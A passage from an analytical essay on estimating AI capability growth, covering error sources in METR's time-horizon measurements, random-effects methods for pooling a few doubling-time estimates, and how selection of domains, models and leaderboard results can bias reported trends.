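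The direction of the error is unclear. Kwa and colleagues argue that long tasks may take people longer than recorded, because METR averages only successful attempts and people fail more than half the time on many of the longer tasks. If so, the newest models' horizons are underestimated and progress is faster than the trend line indicates.

METR's March note gives a reason to expect the opposite. The recorded times are noisy, with 80% of single timings falling within a factor of about three of a task's true length and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times will tend to be ones whose length was overestimated, so many of them are probably shorter than they appear.

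To estimate the size of this effect, METR added extra noise to the task times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The adjustment cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes but made little difference to models before Opus 4.5. METR warns against relying on these numbers. Adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left Opus 4.6's horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%. A simpler check, capping task times at eight hours, lowered recent horizons by 10 to 15%.

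The effect on the trend is smaller. Adding Opus 4.6 to the six models above gives a doubling time of 4.3 months with a horizon of 12 hours, and 4.5 months with the noise-adjusted horizon. The effect will grow as more of the models in the fit have horizons that depend on untimed tasks.

### Too few hard tasks

A test can set an upper limit on a model's time horizon only if the model fails some longer tasks. The longest tasks in METR's suite take people about 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. It failed too few tasks to give a tight upper limit, so the interval for its horizon extends to 66 hours, more than twice the length of any task in the suite.

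A single task can then change the estimate substantially. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task might have moved the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. The 14.5-hour figure appears to predate the March correction. When METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its page of current measurements that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the present task suite.

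The last model in a series also has more influence on the slope than most others, though the earlier points limit its effect. In the example with Opus 4.6 added, changing its horizon to 5 hours lengthens the doubling time from 4.3 to 4.7 months, and changing it to 66 hours shortens the doubling time to 3.8 months. One very uncertain horizon is tolerable in a three-year trend, but several in a row would leave the recent slope almost unmeasured.

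Dropping models with horizons above 16 hours, as *The Customer Is the Builder* does, biases the trend towards slower growth because it removes models for doing well. Two better options are to end the series at a fixed date or to use a method for censored data that treats these horizons as "at least 16 hours".

### The start date

Starting the fit in 2024 instead of 2019 more than halves METR's doubling time. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the new estimates, gives the yearly growth in horizons as about 3.3-fold on METR's original trend and about tenfold on the recent one. The uncertainty interval for any one of these trends does not include the uncertainty about which trend to use.

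Starting the fitting period later brings the estimate closer to current conditions but makes it much less precise. If models appear at a steady rate, halving the period also halves the number of models, and the standard error nearly triples. Dropping the two GPT-4 versions from the six-model example leaves four models, all from 2025. Their doubling time is 4.0 months, with a 95% interval from 2.2 to 22 months. Those four points fit a straight line quite well, but they cover only nine months.

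The estimate also depends heavily on the first points in the trend. On the enlarged suite, the two versions of GPT-4 have almost the same horizon, although OpenAI released them eight months apart. Starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2023 leaves out that flat stretch. A forecaster who chooses the start date after looking at the chart can therefore strongly influence the result.

There is some evidence that growth sped up. Kwa and colleagues found that o3 lay above the trend since 2019 by more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.006). They also found a doubling time of 172 days for 2023–2025 without the shortest tasks, against 207 days for the whole period, but the difference was within the margin of error. For 2024 and 2025 alone, they had only seven frontier models and reported low confidence in that trend.

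The start date is best chosen as part of defining the quantity to be estimated, because putting a wider interval around an estimate of the rate since 2019 doesn't make it an estimate of the rate since 2024.

### The statistical model

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the first stage of its calculation. The fit had included a penalty on large values of β, which made every success curve a little too shallow. This overstated the 50% horizons of the strongest models and understated those of the weakest, so the estimated growth rate was too high. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

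The doubling times of 131 and 89 days date from January, before the correction. If the correction lowered the newest horizon in each fit by the full 20%, did not change the oldest, and lowered those in between proportionately, the doubling times would rise to about 137 and 93 days, a small change compared with the sampling error.

The logistic curve itself is harder to defend because it predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, which models sometimes fail. Those failures flatten the whole fitted curve. METR tested this by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. When METR compared several curves on tasks held out of the fit, a logistic curve with one steepness shared by all models predicted the results best.

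The exponential trend does not depend on the logistic curve. A METR employee who replied to *How to game the METR plot* replaced the curve with a straight line and still found exponential growth. Another commenter, who estimated each horizon only from tasks of similar length, found a similar trend with wider intervals.

In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 26 models' results on all 228 tasks. METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead let the data determine that relationship, and found the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes and something close to a straight line elsewhere. They then compared their two versions with the shared-steepness logistic curve on 12 measures of predictive accuracy, again using held-out tasks. Both versions did better on all 12, though for most individual models the improvement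 was too small to distinguish from chance.

The new method mainly changes the estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their revised horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals. Many of these models are from the GPT-4 era, at the start of any trend fitted from 2023. The methods give nearly the same estimates for the strongest models.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, on a scale that doesn't use human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the paper's revised horizons did. METR's trend line is therefore close to a measure of growth in ability, converted to human time at one average rate for the whole suite. This supports the line's smoothness but makes it harder to pool with trends from other suites, which may have different conversion rates. If most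 of a suite's tasks were in a range where difficulty rises slowly with human time, as it does from 2 to 30 minutes, the same improvement in AI would produce more doublings and therefore a shorter doubling time.

### What a reported interval is worth

METR bootstraps its interval by resampling task families in each round, then tasks within those families, then attempts at each task. The interval therefore reflects uncertainty from the choice of tasks, provided the existing tasks are a fair sample of the intended kind, and from chance variation between attempts. Every round uses the same models, recorded human times and form of success curve. Kwa and colleagues varied the models and human times in a separate sensitivity analysis, but the published interval doesn't include those variations.

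METR's doubling time of 131 days has a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days, which implies a standard error of about 10%. The scatter of models around the line implies another 8%. These errors overlap because the choice of tasks causes some of the scatter, so combining them as if they were independent gives an upper limit of about 13%. Nobody has measured the combined error from human times and the choice of curve. Allowing 10% for it seems reasonable, because that corresponds to misjudging the newest horizon by a factor of 1.7 relative to the oldest. This brings the total standard error to about 17% and widens the 95% interval from 3.5–5.3 months to 3.1–6.0 months.

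The same errors make the 2.9-month figure for models since 2024 more uncertain, because that fit covers about 20 months instead of 32. If it used nine models, its standard error would be nearly 20%, and the 95% interval would run from about 2.0 to 4.2 months. This calculation is rough, but a pooling method needs a standard error for each estimate. For a trend published without an interval, 20% is a sensible minimum if the trend covers a year or two, and a trend fitted to only four or five models needs a larger standard error.

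## Pooling two to five estimates with a random-effects model

A forecaster with a doubling time and a standard error from each of several studies can pool the doubling times by taking a weighted average. The uncertainty of the pooled estimate is harder to work out because it depends on how much the true trends differ between studies, and two to five estimates provide little information about that. Medical statisticians often face the same problem. Mathur (2025), in *Meta-analysis with Jeffreys priors*, notes that meta-analyses in the Cochrane database of health-care reviews include a median of only three studies.

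### The choice of scale

Averaging on the logarithmic scale matters more when studies disagree widely. Doubling times of 3 and 12 months average to 6 months on that scale. Averaging them directly gives the slow study more influence and yields 7.5 months, while averaging the growth rates gives the fast study more influence and yields 4.8 months.

The logarithmic scale also suits the errors, which are roughly proportional to the doubling time, and rules out negative doubling times. All standard errors and values of τ below are in natural logarithms, so a standard error of 0.1 is about 10% of the doubling time.

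### Common-effect and random-effects models

Let yᵢ be the logarithm of the doubling time from study i and sᵢ its standard error. The common-effect model assumes that every study estimates the same true trend μ and that the results differ only through sampling error:

yᵢ = μ + εᵢ, with εᵢ ~ N(0, sᵢ²)

The random-effects model gives each study its own true trend, which lies a distance δᵢ from the average μ:

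yᵢ = μ + δᵢ + εᵢ, with δᵢ ~ N(0, τ²)

When τ is zero, the two models are the same. *Methods for evidence synthesis in the case of very few studies* (Bender, Friede and colleagues, 2018) points out that statisticians usually assume a normal distribution for δᵢ out of convenience. The model also treats the studies as a random sample from all the studies that someone could have done, an assumption that the few published AI trends fit only loosely.

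Both models weight each study by the inverse of its variance:

wᵢ = 1 / (sᵢ² + τ²)

μ̂ = Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ, with standard error 1 / √Σwᵢ

The size of τ affects the weights as well as the uncertainty. If two studies have standard errors of 0.1 and 0.2, the common-effect model gives the more precise one 80% of the weight. With τ at 0.35, its share falls to 55%, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between studies, which a larger study can't reduce. Equal weights are therefore a reasonable approximation when τ is well above the standard errors.

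Bender and colleagues also describe a third model, which allows the true trends to differ but estimates only the average trend of the included studies. The interval around that average can be narrow even if the trends are far apart, because it doesn't apply to any other study. Forecasters rarely want this average, since the tasks that matter for a forecast are seldom on the benchmarks.

### Estimating τ

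The traditional estimate of τ, by DerSimonian and Laird, compares the observed spread with the spread that sampling error alone would produce. With aᵢ = 1/sᵢ² and ȳ as the average weighted by aᵢ, the calculation is

Q = Σaᵢ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

τ̂² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σaᵢ − Σaᵢ²/Σaᵢ)

where k is the number of studies. If there is no heterogeneity, Q is k − 1 on average, so only the excess counts towards τ. A negative result is set to zero. For two studies the formula reduces to

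τ̂² = ((y₁ − y₂)² − s₁² − s₂²) / 2

With so few studies, the estimate of τ is often zero even though the true trends differ. Friede, Röver and colleagues (2016), in *Meta-analysis of two studies in the presence of heterogeneity*, simulated 15,000 pairs of studies for each of several settings, some with standard errors of 0.1 or 0.2, about the size of those for AI trends. When both standard errors were 0.2, the estimate was zero in 52% of pairs at a true τ of 0.2 and in 29% at a true τ of 0.5. A forecaster who gets zero and concludes that the studies agree would often be wrong.

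Other estimators do little better. Two popular alternatives, restricted maximum likelihood and the Paule-Mandel method, give the same answer as DerSimonian-Laird when there are only two studies. The choice of estimator matters much less than whether the interval for μ allows for the uncertainty in τ.

### Intervals for the average trend

The simplest 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of μ̂, as if τ̂ were the true τ. The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman interval (HKSJ) changes two things. It estimates the standard error from the observed spread,

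SE = √( Σwᵢ(yᵢ − μ̂)² / ((k − 1)Σwᵢ) )

and it replaces 1.96 with a multiplier from Student's t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, which is larger because the spread of a few numbers is a poor guide to the true spread.

If the studies are equally precise and τ is much larger than their standard errors, the two methods have the same standard error and differ only in the multiplier, so it is easy to calculate how much difference this makes.

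| Studies | Coverage of the normal interval | Student's t multiplier | Width of HKSJ relative to normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 12.7 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 81% | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 86% | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 88% | 2.8 | 1.4 |

HKSJ has 95% coverage in every row, but with two studies its interval is usually too wide to be useful.

HKSJ can also produce an interval that is too narrow. In one of Friede and colleagues' examples, two trials of the drug Krystexxa gave odds ratios of 6.55 and 7.77 for a side effect. Each trial's interval ran from below 1 to above 50, but the two estimates happened to be close together. The HKSJ standard error was therefore 0.089, compared with 0.765 from the usual formula, and the HKSJ interval was narrower than the normal one. Modified HKSJ prevents this by using the larger of the two standard errors.

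For hacking tasks, AISI and Lyptus estimate doubling times of 4.7 and 5.7 months, which average to 5.2. If both standard errors are 0.2 on the log scale, τ̂ is zero and the normal interval is 3.9 to 6.8 months. HKSJ gives 1.5 to 18 months, and the modified form gives 0.9 to 31. With only two studies, the normal interval relies on both suites having the same true trend, and the other two intervals are too wide to add to what a forecaster already knew.

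### A worked example with three studies

Adding METR's doubling time for software tasks since 2024 gives three recent estimates. The calculation below weights them equally and treats them as independent, although they share some models.

| Study | Tasks | Success rate | Doubling time | Natural logarithm of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, since 2024 | Software and research | 50% | 88.6 days | 4.484 |
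| AISI, since late 2024 | Hacking | 80% | 4.7 months (143 days) | 4.963 |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | Hacking | 50% | 5.7 months (173 days) | 5.156 |

The logarithms average to 4.868, which corresponds to 130 days, or 4.3 months. Their standard deviation is 0.346, so the standard error of the average is 0.346/√3, or 0.200. Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives an interval of 88 to 192 days, while multiplying it by 4.30, the value for three studies, gives 55 to 307 days.

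AISI's figure is for an 80% success rate, and any difference between the trends at 80% and 50% would add to the spread.

The observed spread includes sampling error. If each study has a standard error of 0.1, the DerSimonian-Laird estimate of τ is 0.33, and sampling error alone would produce this much spread about six times in a million. If the standard error is 0.2, which is closer to the errors estimated earlier for such short trends, the estimate of τ falls to 0.28, and sampling error alone would produce this much spread about one time in twenty. In that case, the three results are only weak evidence that the true trends differ.

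METR's doubling time since 2023, 130.8 days, is much closer to the two hacking figures. Using it in place of the 88.6 days raises the pooled estimate to 148 days and narrows the HKSJ interval to 103–212 days. The interval is narrower partly because the three numbers happen to lie close together. If the standard errors are 0.2, the results are closer together than sampling error alone would usually make them, τ̂ is zero, and the modified interval is 90–243 days. Closer agreement between the studies is not a reason to prefer one start date over another.

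### Bayesian pooling and the prior on τ

The calculations so far estimate how much trends differ from the three results alone. A Bayesian analysis adds a prior, a probability distribution for how plausible each value of τ is before looking at these studies. It then computes the interval for μ at each possible τ and averages over them, with more weight on values of τ that fit both the prior and the data.

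The width of the 95% interval for the average trend depends mainly on τ, and three studies are consistent with a wide range of τ values. With standard errors of 0.1, the interval is 101–167 days if τ is fixed at 0.2, 86–196 days if it is 0.35, and 58–289 days if it is 0.7. Doubling the standard errors to 0.2 changes these intervals only to 94–179, 82–205 and 57–296 days.

A common prior for τ is the half-normal distribution, the right half of a bell curve centred on zero, which makes small values the most likely and very large ones improbable. Its scale sets how quickly the probability falls, with about 95% of it below twice the scale. *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* (Röver, Bender and colleagues, 2021) explains that a uniform prior doesn't remove the need to choose a scale, because it gives no usable answer for two studies and tends to produce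 very wide intervals when there are only a few more.

Friede and colleagues recommend scales of 0.5 or 1.0 for medical trials whose results are logarithms of odds ratios. Those numbers don't transfer automatically to doubling times, but the differences they imply are easy to judge. Seide, Röver and Friede (2019), in *Likelihood-based random-effects meta-analysis with few studies*, say the analyst should ask by what factor the true effects could plausibly differ. At a τ of 1.0, the central 95% of true values spans a factor of 50. For doubling times, that range could run from three weeks in some domains to nearly three years in others.

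The half-normal prior on τ with scale 0.5 has a median of 0.34, at which the central 95% of domains span a factor of nearly four. This median is close to a rough estimate from METR's survey. If the survey's range of 2 to 6 months for software and reasoning comes from six to eight benchmarks, their standard deviation is about 0.4 on the logarithmic scale, and removing a sampling error of 0.2 leaves a τ of about 0.35. Including Tesla's self-driving system would make the estimate much larger.

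A scale of 0.5 is thus a reasonable starting point for software and closely related domains. For the three studies above, it gives an interval of 73–233 days. A forecaster who thinks the studies measure almost the same thing could use 0.25, which gives 87–195 days, and one who expects large differences could use 1.0, which gives 57–298 days. With a scale of 0.5, raising the standard errors from 0.1 to 0.2 changes the interval only slightly, to 75–226 days.

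Mathur tested two priors that don't require the analyst to choose a scale. Both are versions of the Jeffreys prior, which a formula derives from the statistical model and the studies' standard errors. If all the studies have the same standard error s, they are

Jeffreys1: p(τ) ∝ τ / (τ² + s²)

Jeffreys2: p(τ) ∝ τ / (τ² + s²)^(3/2)

Jeffreys1 is for estimating μ alone, while Jeffreys2 is for estimating both μ and τ. Jeffreys2 puts less probability on large values of τ and so gives narrower intervals. In the three-study example, Jeffreys1 gives almost the same interval as HKSJ, and Jeffreys2 gives 77 to 219 days, close to the result with a half-normal scale of 0.5.

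The table collects the intervals around the pooled estimate of 130 days, using standard errors of 0.1.

| Method | 95% interval for the average, in days |
|---|---|
| Common effect | 116–146 |
| DerSimonian-Laird with normal multiplier | 88–192 |
| HKSJ | 55–307 |
| Half-normal prior, scale 0.25 | 87–195 |
| Half-normal prior, scale 0.5 | 73–233 |
| Half-normal prior, scale 1.0 | 57–298 |
| Jeffreys1 | 55–307 |
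| Jeffreys2 | 77–219 |

The common-effect interval leaves out two of the three estimates it summarises, METR's 89 days and Lyptus's 173.

### Coverage and width in simulations

In a simulation, statisticians choose the true values of μ and τ, generate many sets of artificial studies, and count how often each method's interval contains μ. Friede, Röver and colleagues (2016), in *Meta-analysis of few small studies in orphan diseases*, did this for three, five and ten studies. They also ran a simulation modelled on three small trials of drugs for children with liver transplants, with τ set at 0.75 and 10,000 repetitions. Its results, with widths in logarithms of the odds ratio, were:

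| Method | Coverage | Mean width |
|---|---|---|
| DerSimonian-Laird with normal multiplier | 91.7% | 2.51 |
| Modified HKSJ | 99.9% | 5.58 |
| Uniform prior from 0 to 4 | 100.0% | 4.84 |
| Half-normal prior, scale 1.0 | 98.0% | 3.00 |
| Half-normal prior, scale 0.5 | 94.2% | 2.38 |

The half-normal prior with scale 0.5 gave coverage closest to 95% and the shortest intervals. The modified HKSJ interval almost always contained the true value, but it was more than twice as wide. The DerSimonian-Laird estimate of τ was zero in 52% of the simulated sets.

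The normal interval's coverage would be lower than 91.7% on capability trends. The liver trials had standard errors of roughly 0.7 to 1.1, about as large as τ, so sampling error accounted for much of the spread. With standard errors of 0.2 and a τ of 0.35, heterogeneity makes up three quarters of the variance of each result, so coverage would be nearer the 81% calculated above for three studies.

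For pairs of studies, Friede and colleagues found that the normal interval could have less than 95% coverage even at a τ of 0.1. HKSJ performed well when the two studies were equally precise, and the modified form also performed well when they were not, but both produced extremely long intervals. The Bayesian intervals were much shorter. With a scale of 0.5, their coverage was reasonable for τ up to 0.5 and considerably lower above that.

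This dependence on the true τ is a general feature of Bayesian intervals. As Röver and colleagues explain, these intervals have the right coverage on average over the prior for τ, but they contain the true value too often when τ is small and too rarely when it is large. A prior that is too narrow therefore causes the same overconfidence as an estimate of zero.

Seide and colleagues examined two, three, five and ten studies, including cases where one study was ten times larger or smaller than the rest. Coverage could fall to 40% for both Bayesian and conventional methods in extreme scenarios, some of which had differences between studies that the researchers considered unrealistically large. With more than two studies, one large study among small ones usually harmed the conventional methods more than one small study among large ones. Combining a precise METR trend with several rough ones is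 like pooling one large study with small ones, though the imbalance is much smaller than tenfold.

Mathur's simulations covered 2 to 20 studies and more than 2,500 scenarios, each with 500 repetitions. When the true effects followed a normal distribution, coverage exceeded 94% in 98% of scenarios with Jeffreys1, 88% with Jeffreys2 and 80% with HKSJ, though HKSJ's coverage rarely fell below about 93%. Jeffreys1 usually had the widest intervals.

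For yes-or-no outcomes and at most five studies, Jeffreys2 intervals were on average 51% narrower than HKSJ intervals, and their coverage was generally at least as good. For continuous outcomes with at most five studies and a τ of 0.5, the coverage of Jeffreys2 dropped to between 89% and 93%. The result for continuous outcomes is more relevant to pooling trends, because the logarithm of a doubling time is continuous.

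### Where the recommendations differ

For two studies, Bender and colleagues suggest using the common-effect model unless there are strong arguments against it. They argue that researchers already draw conclusions from a single study, so it would be odd if adding a second made any conclusion impossible. In their example, two trials of belatacept, a drug for kidney-transplant patients, each showed a statistically significant benefit, but the HKSJ interval for the pair was so wide that it would have led to the opposite decision.

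Friede and colleagues advise against ignoring heterogeneity in such cases and recommend a Bayesian analysis with a plausible prior. Bender and colleagues, who include Tim Friede, accept Bayesian pooling where reliable prior information exists but keep HKSJ as the standard for random effects. Seide and colleagues call the Bayesian approach a promising compromise. Mathur prefers HKSJ for continuous outcomes, including in very small meta-analyses, and Jeffreys2 for yes-or-no outcomes.

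Much of the disagreement is about whether outside knowledge of τ is good enough to use. HKSJ uses none, and its interval of 55 to 307 days fairly reflects the information in the three estimates alone. But forecasters know more than that, and a prior, unlike HKSJ, lets them rule out implausibly large values of τ. A τ of 2, for example, would mean that doubling times in neighbouring domains commonly differ by a factor of ten or more, and nothing in the measurements of software, reasoning or hacking suggests this.

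The common-effect default suits two trials that follow the same protocol, but the METR, AISI and Lyptus trends come from different tasks and different ways of timing people, which is a strong argument against using it here. The half-normal prior with a scale of 0.5 is better for the main analysis, provided the forecaster also reports the results for 0.25 and 1.0. Bender and colleagues recommend a similar check, repeating the calculation with τ fixed at several reasonable values. Choosing the prior after seeing the intervals would let the forecaster pick the preferred result. In the belatacept example, the pooled benefit was significant with a scale of 0.5 but not with 1.0.

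### The trend in a new domain or in one of the studies

The intervals so far are for μ, the average trend. For a domain that nobody has measured, the prediction interval also includes τ:

μ̂ ± t × √(τ̂² + SE²)

For the three studies, using the whole observed standard deviation of 0.346 in place of τ̂ and the t multiplier of 4.30 gives an interval of 23 to 726 days. This interval is for the next study's estimate, because the observed spread includes sampling error. Removing a sampling error of 0.1 gives 25 to 687 days for the true trend. Some statisticians use k − 2 degrees of freedom instead of k − 1, which for three studies would give an interval from about one day to almost half a century.

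The half-normal prior with scale 0.5 gives a prediction interval of about 41 to 410 days, which still spans a factor of ten. The interval for the average trend spans a factor of about three. More studies would narrow the interval for the average towards zero width, but the prediction interval would never become narrower than the real spread between domains.

The same calculation on untransformed doubling times would give a prediction interval from minus 79 to 349 days. A negative doubling time would mean that horizons were shrinking, which none of the three studies gives any reason to expect.

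If the forecast concerns a domain that one of the studies measured, pooling can improve that study's estimate by moving it towards the average. With equal standard errors s, the adjusted logarithm is

(1 − B)yᵢ + Bμ̂, with B = s² / (s² + τ²)

For METR's 89-day doubling time, a standard error of 0.2 and a τ of 0.35 give B = 0.25 and an adjusted figure of 97 days. With τ at 0.2, the adjusted figure would be 107 days. The adjustment is small when domains differ a lot, because hacking trends are then weak evidence about software. A forecast about software should start from the adjusted figure rather than the pooled 130 days, which averages over software and hacking.

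### When not to pool

Bender and colleagues advise against pooling when studies differ too much for an average to be meaningful. With many studies, an analyst could look for the cause of the differences and pool within similar groups, but two to five are too few for that. The analyst can instead report the results side by side and state what they have in common. For instance, all three estimates in the worked example are below six months, which is informative even without an average.

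With so few estimates, τ̂ is often zero or far too small, so it can't reliably show when studies differ too much to pool. The decision to pool has to depend on what the studies measured. For example, Tesla's self-driving trend would not belong in the same average as METR's software trend even if their doubling times were identical.

Estimates of algorithmic efficiency make the danger clearer. They measure how quickly better methods reduce the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance. Published estimates include annual reductions of about 3-fold, about 6-fold, and 16- to 60-fold. The lowest is for accuracy in predicting text, and the middle one uses scores across many benchmarks. The highest describes how much less computing power later models need than an earlier frontier model did to reach the same capability.

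If we use the geometric midpoint of the highest range, 31-fold a year, the required computing power halves every 7.6, 4.6 and 2.4 months respectively. The geometric mean of these halving times is 4.4 months, equivalent to a 6.6-fold reduction a year. This isn't the rate for predicting text, for benchmark scores or for catching up, even though it looks sensible and is close to the middle estimate. Someone forecasting how soon smaller developers can match today's best models needs the catch-up rate. Averaging it with the other two would make the wait look much longer than the catch-up evidence implies.

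## How selection decides which trends are measured and reported

A pooling method can use only the estimates that researchers have made and published. If they measure and publish fast trends more readily than slow ones, the pooled doubling time will be too short, and neither a larger τ nor a better prior will correct it. Selection can enter when someone picks a domain, builds the tasks, chooses the models, fits the trend line or quotes the result. Researchers have documented selection at some of these stages, but it is only plausible at others. Some omissions also make progress look slower than it is.

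### What a filter on results does to the average

Suppose horizons truly double 2.0 times a year, or once every six months. Many teams estimate this rate, each with a standard error of 0.5 doublings a year, but only the teams that find more than 2.0 publish. If the estimates follow a normal distribution, those in the upper half lie on average √(2/π), or 0.80, standard errors above the true rate:

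mean published rate = 2.0 + 0.80 × 0.5 = 2.4 doublings a year

Readers would take the doubling time to be five months, although no team made a mistake.

Adding studies makes readers more confident in an estimate that is still wrong. Pooling four published results with the common-effect model would typically give an interval of 4.2 to 6.3 months, which includes the true value, but pooling sixteen would narrow it to 4.5 to 5.6 months, which excludes it. The results would also seem to agree unusually well, with a standard deviation of 0.30 compared with the 0.5 that sampling error produces without a filter, so the estimate of τ would usually be zero.

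The bias is proportional to the standard error. With a standard error of 0.2 instead of 0.5, the apparent doubling time would be 5.6 months. Trends over short periods have the largest standard errors, so selection biases them most. Weaker selection also reduces the bias. If half the teams with slow results published as well, the apparent doubling time would again be 5.6 months, even with a standard error of 0.5.

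Nobody has shown that AI trends are filtered as strictly as in this example. Slow trends do get published, including doubling times of 8 months (AISI) and 9.8 months (Lyptus) for hacking, and 20 months (METR) for Tesla's self-driving system.

### Which domains and tasks researchers measure

Benchmarks take work to build, and few people will build one for a skill that AI models seem unlikely to acquire soon. METR says it is plausible that benchmark builders favour domains where progress is likely in the months after publication. If so, its survey of nine benchmarks would overrepresent fast trends. Gaps in coverage are easier to establish. METR notes that existing benchmarks mostly leave out the key skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

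Selecting domains can distort the average more than selecting lucky results does, because the true trends may differ widely between domains. Suppose the average doubling time is six months, the true trends have a standard deviation (τ) of 0.35 across domains, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.2, both on the logarithmic scale. If researchers reported only the domains with faster-than-average results, the pooled doubling time would be about 4.4 months. Three quarters of that shift would come from real differences between domains and a quarter from luck. The 4.4-month estimate would be nearly right for the reported domains but much too short for the rest.

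Within a domain, researchers prefer tasks that a computer can run and score cheaply. METR points out that such tasks are also easy to improve on through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. METR therefore expects benchmarks to be easier for AI than real work in the same domain. It doesn't know whether the gap is a constant factor, which wouldn't change the trend's slope, or a difference in the rate of progress.

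The tasks in METR's suite are self-contained, while most projects that take people months require collaboration. METR warned in January 2026 that the suite's task distribution is loosely defined, so reasonable ways of extending it to longer tasks could give quite different trends. Kwa and colleagues found that models improved at a similar pace on messy and tidy tasks, which is some evidence that the rate of progress doesn't differ between the suite and real work. But even their messiest tasks had to allow automatic scoring, so the comparison covers only the tidier end of real work.

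Some benchmark builders pick problems because current models fail them. METR says some visual puzzles were chosen this way. Models fail some problems by bad luck, so the first scores on such a benchmark are a little too low, and the next models would score higher even if they were no more capable. This could steepen the early part of a trend, though nobody has measured by how much.

### Witkin's critique of METR's sample

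The people whose times METR records on its tasks are also a sample, and Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that this sample is too small and too unusual to support METR's chart. METR recruited the engineers mainly through its employees' professional networks. About 140 of them made 563 attempts at the HCAST software tasks, and Witkin infers that METR ended up with around three usable times per task, many from the same people.

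He also objects that METR paid by the hour, which rewards slow work. The bonuses he describes weaken this point. Everyone who succeeded earned a bonus of half the hourly rate times the average number of hours participants took, and the fastest person earned a further bonus of the full rate times that average. At $100 an hour and an average of four hours, an engineer who succeeds in four hours earns $600, while one who finishes first in two hours earns $800. Someone with no hope of finishing first still earns more by taking longer.

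Timings that are too long would make the trend appear too fast only if the excess grew with task length. That could happen, since people paid by the hour have more room to stretch out a long task, but testing it would require new timings under different pay. A commenter on Transformer, the publication that ran Witkin's article, suggested that he write down predictions of this kind and ask METR or another group to test them. The commenter also cited METR's nine-benchmark survey against critics who had expected the exponential trend to hold only for software.

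Witkin would instead headline the finding that no model in the 2025 paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. This again concerns how well models perform more than how fast they improve.

His point about public solutions is more directly relevant to the slope. About a third of HCAST tasks have solutions online, where they can enter a model's training data. Of the 35 task families that Witkin could match to METR's suite, 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks without solutions. Newer models have had more chance to train on this material, so memorised answers could make the trend look too fast. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell when METR left out the public tasks, which is consistent with that, although a handful of tasks caused nearly all of the drop.

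### Keeping only the record-setters

Fitting the line to frontier models is well justified, but it also selects for measurements that are high by chance. If several equally able models appear at about the same time, the one with the highest measured horizon sets the record, and its measurement is probably too high. The expected overestimate depends on the number of candidates. The last column of the table assumes a standard error of half a doubling, which is about what METR's intervals imply for most models.

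| Equally able models | Expected excess of the best, in standard errors | Resulting overstatement of the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | None |
| 2 | 0.56 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 34% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 43% |

These percentages are upper limits. Because METR tests every model on the same tasks, much of the error raises or lowers all the horizons together and doesn't affect which model ranks first.

The measured trend gets steeper only when the excess grows over time. Suppose horizons truly double every six months for two years, with one serious candidate at the start and four at the end. The measured rise is then 4.5 doublings instead of 4, so the doubling time appears to be 5.3 months. Growing measurement error has a similar effect. With two candidates throughout, a rise in the standard error from 0.5 doublings to the 0.93 implied by Opus 4.6's interval would shorten the apparent doubling time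 to 5.7 months.

Luck matters little when each new model is much better than the last, because every model sets a record regardless of measurement error. On METR's enlarged suite, each new record in 2025 beat the last by 0.6 to 1.0 doublings. Luck therefore probably has little effect on METR's trend, but the effect will grow if developers release more models with smaller improvements between them.

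Missing models have a more visible effect. METR compared two sets of results on the AIME mathematics contest and found a steeper trend in the one that lacked models from early 2024. The LiveCodeBench series begins with Claude 3 Haiku, and METR thinks the larger Claude 3 Opus would plausibly have done much better. Without Opus, the series starts too low and later progress looks faster.

### Private tests and public scores

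Developers can also select among their own results. The best evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The operators convert the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these comparisons and found that the operators let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10. The study found no private versions from academic laboratories.

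To see how much a developer could gain by publishing only its best score, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of their own models without telling the operators. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so chance could easily produce a 17-point gap. Publishing the better of two identical copies would gain about 6 points on average, and publishing the best of 27 would gain about 21. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, but part of that gap may be a real difference in quality.

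The size of the gain in the study's simulation is unclear. In one passage, testing 10 versions raises the best score by about 100 points, but in another, testing 20 raises it by about 50. These figures can't both describe the same simulation, because the expected best score rises with the number of versions tested.

Choosing the best of many versions is also normal product development, and the public gets a better model if the versions differ in quality. Only the part of the score due to luck is a bias. A related worry is training for the test. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a similar test from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they acknowledge this in the paper.

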